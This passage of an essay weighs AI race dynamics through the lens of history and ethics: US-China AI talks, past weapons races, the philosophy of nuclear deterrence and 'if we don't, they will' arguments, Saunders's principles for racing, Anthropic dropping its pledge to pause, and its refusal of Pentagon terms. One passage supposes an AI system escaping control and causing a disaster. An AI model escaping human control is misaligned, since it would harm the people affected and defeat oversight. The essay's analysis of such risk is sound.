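Trump and Xi met in Washington on 23–25 September. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that they agreed to use dialogue between their countries to prevent AI misuse, and that the countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". American officials had already described plans for a formal dialogue, possibly with a way to communicate about serious AI incidents, which goes a little further than Sacks had asked.

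Agreements in such general terms can cause trouble later. If American officials thought that China had promised something specific, for example about military AI, and Chinese officials did not, the Americans might take ordinary Chinese behaviour for a broken promise. Each side would have a mistaken second-order belief about what the other thought it had agreed to.

The talks reveal little about whether either government is hostile or frightened. Talking requires almost no sacrifice, so a hostile government would probably agree to it as readily as a frightened one. A channel for reporting incidents can still help governments that distrust each other. If an AI system built in one country caused damage in the other, the first government could quickly explain that it was an accident, and the second could say how it had interpreted the event. If both governments told the truth, this could keep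 a single misreading from starting a long conflict, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game.

Beliefs about the rival have already affected policy on both sides. Trump cites China as a reason not to regulate AI, and American officials defend chip restrictions partly as a way to stay ahead. The Beijing Review essay argues that the restrictions make China try harder to become self-reliant, which convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions.

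Outside observers disagree about whether the two governments can escape this pattern. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts warn that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". According to the title of an Atlantic Council article from the same week, readers should not count on Trump and Xi to slow AI down, but should not rule it out either. The most important question about the case is what either leader would do with a decisive advantage. There may be no written answer, because the leaders may not have decided.

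### What the cases share

In the three weapons races, the clearest mistakes were much more about what the rival was doing than about how hostile it was. The Americans judged Hitler's character correctly but overestimated his progress towards a bomb. Soviet leaders in 1948 were right that the United States was a serious rival, but they thought its hydrogen bomb programme was much bigger than it was. The West, however, badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

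Contrary evidence also had limited effect. American scientists went on building the atomic bomb after the Strasbourg discovery, and Soviet officers went on suspecting the Americans after finding only road salt and a water tower. Both countries' programmes had employees, budgets and supporters that no longer depended on the original reason. This suggests that accurate intelligence is most useful before a project begins.

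People inside each race often benefited when their rival looked dangerous. Smirnov could cite a dangerous rival to defend his programme, and OpenAI's founders could cite one to recruit. But the weapons scientists who feared Hitler could also advance their careers by working on the bomb, and their fear was still reasonable.

Nixon's renunciation is the only case here in which a government gave up a whole class of weapons hoping others would do the same, but the Soviet Union did not follow. One failure proves little about restraint in general, especially when there were no inspections and an American double agent was telling Moscow that the restraint was fake.

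Five famous races cannot show how often rivals misjudge each other, because famous cases are not typical. Suppose there are 100 rivalries, and the two sides badly misjudge each other in 20 of them. If half of those 20 lead to a famous race, but only a tenth of the other 80 do, 10 famous races will involve a bad misjudgement and 8 will not. A historian who studied only the famous races would find bad misjudgement in 56% of them, although it happened in only 20% of all rivalries. Stein made a similar complaint about scholars who study only the crises that ended in war.

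Rivalries that ended quietly get much less attention, and few people outside the field have heard of the one between Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s and 1980s, each country had a nuclear programme that worried the other. They began to visit each other's facilities and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and neither ever built a bomb.

The available records distort the picture too. Historians know a lot about German physics because the Allies captured the physicists, and about the Soviet biological programme because people defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. A government that survives can keep its files closed, so historians are less likely to learn when its fears were justified or how it reassured a rival. All five cases also have Americans on at least one side, and four are between the United States and a communist rival or Nazi Germany. Two democracies, or two small neighbours,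 might judge each other differently.

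## When it is right to accept losing

A side that refuses to build a weapon or break a promise may lose to a rival that has no such scruples. If the rival would use its victory well, the loss may not matter much. The choice is harder when a side expects its restraint to let a worse rival win. It might then be obliged to accept losing, obliged to win, or free to choose.

Philosophers argued about this most thoroughly in the 1970s and 1980s, in debates over nuclear deterrence. The United States threatened to devastate Soviet society if the Soviet Union attacked. Carrying out the threat would have killed millions of innocent people, but many thought that without the threat the Soviet Union would dominate the world.

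### Giving up the deterrent whatever follows

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that the West should give up its nuclear deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own. They were firm anti-communists. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they thought the West might then end up at best like Finland, which had to defer to Moscow, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia.

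Their argument has three premises:

1. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people, whatever good might come of it. "Innocent" here means people who take no part in the fighting, such as children.
2. If an act is wrong, it is also wrong to intend to do it under certain conditions.
3. Deterrence requires a real intention to kill innocent people if the other side attacks.

If all three are true, deterrence is wrong whatever would happen without it.

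One could deny the third premise by saying that a leader could bluff. The three philosophers reply that a deterrent also depends on people such as submarine crews, who must really be ready to fire when ordered. The weapons might also deter just by existing, without any threat. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from about 1982, Grisez thought it was too late to rely on this, because the United States had already made an explicit threat. If it withdrew the threat but kept the weapons, he thought, the Soviet Union might strike while it believed the Americans were unready to retaliate. This reply is odd coming from Grisez, because it appeals to consequences.

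Grisez denied that he was arguing for "better red than dead". He thought the two could not be compared on a common scale, and that Soviet domination would be a frightful evil that some people should be prepared to die to prevent. For him the issue was "not our readiness to suffer evil, but rather our willingness to do it".

The second premise is the weakest. Grisez defends it with the example of an armed robber who is prepared to shoot but hopes he won't have to. Grisez argues that the robber has a murderer's will even if nobody resists. But the robber forms his intention in order to commit a crime, whereas a government forms its own to prevent one. Even some opponents of deterrence think the argument fails here. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who favoured American nuclear disarmament, rejected the argument from wrongful intentions in *Deterrence and Deontology*.

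### Kavka's paradoxes

The best-known attack on the second premise came from the American philosopher Gregory Kavka. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, accepts that retaliation would be wrong and asks whether it could still be right to intend it. He imagines a country in the following position:

- It can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only if it really intends to retaliate against innocent people, because its rival would see through a bluff.
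- The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong.

Kavka also assumes that when an enormous amount of harm and injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He draws three paradoxes from this.

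1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but this one matters because of its effect on the rival.
2. A rational and good person cannot form the intention, because such a person knows there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it. A vengeful person could form it easily.
3. A good person may therefore have a duty to become worse, for instance by going through a re-education programme that leaves him willing to take revenge.

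Kavka compares three people in this position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, another corrupts himself and prevents it, and a third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails. Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the one who fails. The one who refuses seems to care too much about his own purity, and the one who succeeds may not have been very good to begin with.

The weakest part of Kavka's argument is the claim that any real country is in this position. He concedes that few agents are, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working. The risk of actually retaliating also has to be small, and it grows the longer a country relies on its threat. If the chance of a war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be 39%.

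### Comparing the consequences

Other philosophers reached the same conclusion as Finnis and his co-authors without relying on an absolute rule. In 1982 Douglas Lackey argued for unilateral American nuclear disarmament by comparing the likely deaths with and without it, an argument he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (1985). A war between two nuclear powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If saving lives matters most, deterrence is better only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. For example, if disarmament carried a 3% chance of a one-sided attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 0.2%. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that effective.

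His weakest premise is this comparison of probabilities. Neither kind of war had ever happened between nuclear powers, so past cases could not supply an estimate. Disarmament might also cause wars elsewhere. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, a hostile 1988 review of Finnis and his co-authors, argues that the American deterrent had helped to prevent a Soviet nuclear attack on China. This objection hurts Lackey, whose case depends on the number of deaths, more than the three philosophers, who could say that such an attack would be the Soviet Union's crime, not the West's.

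McMahan (1986) describes a related argument that takes domination into account. Someone who thinks nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet rule might accept a higher chance of Soviet rule in return for a lower chance of war. Suppose domination counts as 10 units of harm and war as 100, deterrence carries a 5% chance of war, and disarmament carries a 40% chance of domination. The expected harm is then 5 with deterrence and 4 with disarmament, so disarmament is slightly better. If war counts as only 50 units, the expected harm from deterrence falls to 2.5, and deterrence is better.

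Kavka thought nobody knew such numbers. People could judge which disaster was worse and which was more likely, but not by how much. In such cases, he proposed choosing the option less likely to lead to any disaster. In the example that means deterrence, because its risk is 5% rather than 40%. The rule's weak point is that he meant it for disasters of roughly comparable size. If nuclear war could end human life and Soviet rule might last only decades, the two were not comparable.

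### "If we don't, they will"

People who refuse to work on a dangerous technology often hear that someone else will do it instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with small children, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist, so the weapons will probably advance faster.

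If only results matter, George should take the job, but Williams thought he would be right to refuse. In his view, people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not for other people's. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments his life is built on. A theory that requires him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful is an attack on his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's actions and deepest convictions.

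Even Williams, the best-known defender of integrity, thought that the size and certainty of a harm could outweigh integrity. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty innocent villagers but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot the one villager.

Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. He accepted that refusing to do something is sometimes pointless because someone else will do it, but he thought people use this excuse too freely. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so next time each takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to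 notice still counts. If several AI companies each add a little to the risk of a catastrophe, none can excuse itself by pointing out that its share is small.

The replacement argument also works only if replacement is very likely. Suppose the work would do 100 units of harm if the enthusiast did it and 80 if George did. If the laboratory were certain to find the enthusiast, George would prevent 20 units by taking the job. If the chance were only 50%, refusing would lead to an expected 50 units of harm and accepting would lead to 80. Taking the job does less harm only if the chance of replacement is above 80%. George also has a reason to overestimate that chance, because he needs the money.

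### Leaders with dirty hands

George is deciding mainly about his own life, but a president who gives up a deterrent decides for millions of people who may not share the principle. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction, which means doing what is right and leaving the result to God, from an ethic of responsibility, which means answering for the foreseeable results. Weber thought that politicians need an ethic of responsibility because their work ultimately relies on force. But he also admired a politician who fully feels his responsibility for the consequences and still reaches a point where he cannot in good conscience go further.

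In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that leaders may break the rule against attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat. He thought Britain faced such an emergency when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany, and that this could justify bombing German cities, but not the bombing that continued after the danger had passed.

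Walzer thought that the bomber crews had done their duty but still bore guilt for killing unjustly. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, in which a leader does the right thing overall and still commits a real wrong. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls it "intellectual suicide" to say that an act is wrong but must be done, and thinks Walzer comes close to saying so. One practical defence of Walzer is that a leader who expects to feel guilty has a reason to use the exception rarely and to stop as soon as the emergency ends.

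Either side in a technology race can declare an emergency whenever it likes. The American fear of a German atomic bomb plausibly met Walzer's test in 1942, but not after the Strasbourg papers showed how little the Germans had done. Anyone who uses the same argument to justify racing to superintelligence would have to show that the rival is close to getting it and would probably do terrible things with it. Walzer thought that nuclear deterrence rested on a supreme emergency that had become permanent, and that governments therefore had a duty to look for a way out.

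### Racing as a risk to other people

The argument of Finnis et al. does not apply directly to AI, because their rule is about intentional killing and AI developers don't intend to kill anyone. If an AI system escaped control and caused a disaster, that would be an accident. Kavka illustrates the difference with someone who drives a sick person to hospital at a dangerous speed, and so knowingly risks killing somebody by accident.

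The deontological objection to racing, that it breaks a moral rule whatever its results, therefore has to be about risk. It holds that nobody may expose others to a serious chance of death without their consent, even to stop someone else from exposing them to a greater one. Lackey makes a similar argument about deterrence. In 1985 the five countries that practised it had a third of the world's people, and the other two-thirds faced the danger of nuclear war without having agreed to it. He also compares deterrence with driving, which most people accept. If drivers kill 20,000 people a year in the United States and a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside it, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many.

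Defenders of safety-minded AI companies sometimes compare them to a surgeon who performs a risky operation on a dying patient, because the danger already exists and the company is trying to reduce it. Critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that you may not murder someone just because another killer would otherwise do it. The murder comparison is too harsh on a company that is trying to prevent deaths, but the point about consent is good. No company can ask everyone in the world for consent, but it can tell the public how large it thinks the risk is and support laws that would restrain both it and its competitors.

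A rule against imposing any risk at all would forbid driving and many vaccination campaigns, so the objection needs a threshold. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, proposes some. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, says that people are racing when they do something otherwise harmful because they think it is better for the world if they win than if someone else does. He offers eight principles for people in this position:

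1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. Decide in advance when you would stop racing, and how.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about how close the race is.
5. Judge how bad it would be if your opponent won, and weigh this against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation.
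7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your principles. The safest default is then to leave.

Saunders suggests that benefits might need to be ten times the harms, to allow for mistakes, and that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world is probably too high. He prefers rules to case-by-case calculation because people in a race may be biased, misinformed or deliberately misled. The thresholds are his own judgement, but the fourth principle has strong historical support, since the United States would have learned much sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb if it had looked harder.

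Saunders's own career shows that acting with integrity can have a downside. OpenAI's draft rules for dangerous models did not state whether the company would release a system that it knew posed a critical risk. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to, and OpenAI adopted one. He later resigned because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, and he writes that many or all of the others who had spoken up also left. Like George, they avoided work they objected to, but OpenAI lost people who might have objected again.

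### What decides a case

People who accept an absolute rule need to know only whether an act breaks it. For everyone else, whether to accept losing depends on five facts about the case.

Whether a side should accept losing depends partly on the size of the value gap and how good the evidence for it is. A modest change in how bad a rival's victory seems can reverse the decision, as in the worked example of a race. In 1942 there was overwhelming evidence that a German victory would be terrible. OpenAI's founders had far less reason to think that Demis Hassabis would become a dictator. A side that wants to win also has a motive to think badly of its rival, so it should be suspicious of its own estimate of the gap.

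The rival's response matters too. If the rival responds to restraint by holding back as well, the principled side doesn't lose. If the rival carries on, as the Soviet Union did after Nixon gave up biological weapons, there has to be another reason for restraint. Nixon had one, because the United States had little use for the weapons.

Winning may also destroy what made victory worthwhile. Grisez thought that a country willing to commit mass murder had made its concern for liberty and justice hollow. Kavka's third paradox suggests how something similar could happen in business. A company that joins a race because it is more careful than its rivals may have to hire and promote people who are good at racing, until it is no more careful than its competitors.

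Whether it is right to accept losing depends partly on whether the people who bear the loss agreed to it. A company that turns down a contract mainly gives up its own money, while a government that disarms may give up its citizens' freedom. But winning can also impose losses on people who never agreed to them, such as the two-thirds of the world in Lackey's argument.

Finally, some losses are reversible. Finnis and his co-authors expected that, at worst, the West would end up like Poland and Czechoslovakia. Both countries threw off Soviet control in 1989, two years after the book appeared, whereas nobody could have reversed a nuclear war. In hindsight this favours those who feared war more than domination, although Soviet control might have lasted longer if the West had fallen under it too. Superintelligence could make defeat as permanent as disaster if it let a tyranny last for ever.

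### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced a version of this question twice in one week. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's safety policy had, since 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February Anthropic published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

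Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the replacement argument as the main reason. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

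The argument is stronger than saying others will do it anyway, because it predicts that a pause would make things worse. That is true only if continuing reduces the risk from other developers by more than the risk it adds. Suppose other developers would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic paused, but only an 8% risk if it continued. Continuing would be safer if Anthropic's own models added a separate 1% risk, for a total of about 9%, but pausing would be safer if they added 3%, for a total of about 11%. Anthropic gave no such figures.

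The company has a commercial interest in thinking itself more responsible than its competitors, so its estimate of the value gap also deserves some suspicion. Saunders thinks some Western laboratories would handle dangerous AI more responsibly than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change.

Some evidence suggests that restraint can influence competitors. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. But publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, so this does not show that others would have joined a pause. That was never tested, because Anthropic dropped the pledge before it had to keep it. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

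Critics focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a company harms itself by going back on its word, even if it has a strong reason. This matters here because Anthropic still wants others to rely on its commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred to respond flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens. A pledge to pause is useful in the same way, because a company is most likely to want to abandon it when competition is fiercest.

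Anthropic kept some restraint. It promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, and public safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It also kept some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. In the terms used for rivals, it moved from unconditional to conditional principle. Conditional restraint is easier to defend when others might race ahead, but it does little good until someone can check what those others are doing.

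Anthropic's reasons support a conditional pledge better than they support dropping the old one so early. The company could have kept its promise to pause, with an exception for when a competitor with weaker safeguards was about to overtake it. The thresholds would still have been ambiguous, but Anthropic would have had to show that the exception applied before using it. The people who would bear the risk never agreed to it, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

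### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Two days later Anthropic rejected the same kind of argument. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company's head, Dario Amodei, said that it "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

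Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract by refusing. The Pentagon also threatened to label it a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to remove the safeguards.

Amodei had a different reason for each restriction. He opposed fully autonomous weapons because today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" (ARY News, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). That objection could disappear as the systems improve, but his objection to mass surveillance is closer to a fixed principle. DW quotes his view that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". If the purpose of staying ahead of China is to protect democracy,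 using AI to watch the whole population could defeat that purpose.

Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* also quotes him as saying that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not the head of a company, and Saunders's first principle favours the broadest legitimate authority. However, a company's refusal to help with something does not in itself stop the government from doing it. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and NTD's *Anthropic Rejects Pentagon's Request in AI Safeguards Dispute* quotes him acknowledging that it may choose other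 contractors.

Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to "any lawful purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Anthropic's refusal alone was therefore unlikely to prevent either use, though it may have encouraged others. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that on the same day, more than 100 Google workers sent their company a letter asking for similar limits. The letter shows that some Google employees agreed with Anthropic, but not that Google would change its terms.

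Anthropic accepted the replacement argument on Tuesday and acted against it on Thursday. The two choices may still be consistent, because different people would bear the loss. If a pause let a reckless developer take the lead, everyone might suffer, perhaps permanently. If Anthropic lost a contract, most of the loss would fall on the company, which could sign another one later. Anthropic also had more control over the harm it was refusing to cause, because it could keep its own model out of a surveillance programme but could not protect the world from other companies' models.

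The strongest reason for Anthropic to give in would be that its refusal endangered soldiers or helped China. But the Pentagon could not easily claim both that Anthropic's restrictions were a grave danger and that other companies could do the work. If competitors could replace Claude, the refusal did little to harm national security or to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. If they couldn't, the refusal put the military at greater risk, but it also made it harder to use AI for mass surveillance.
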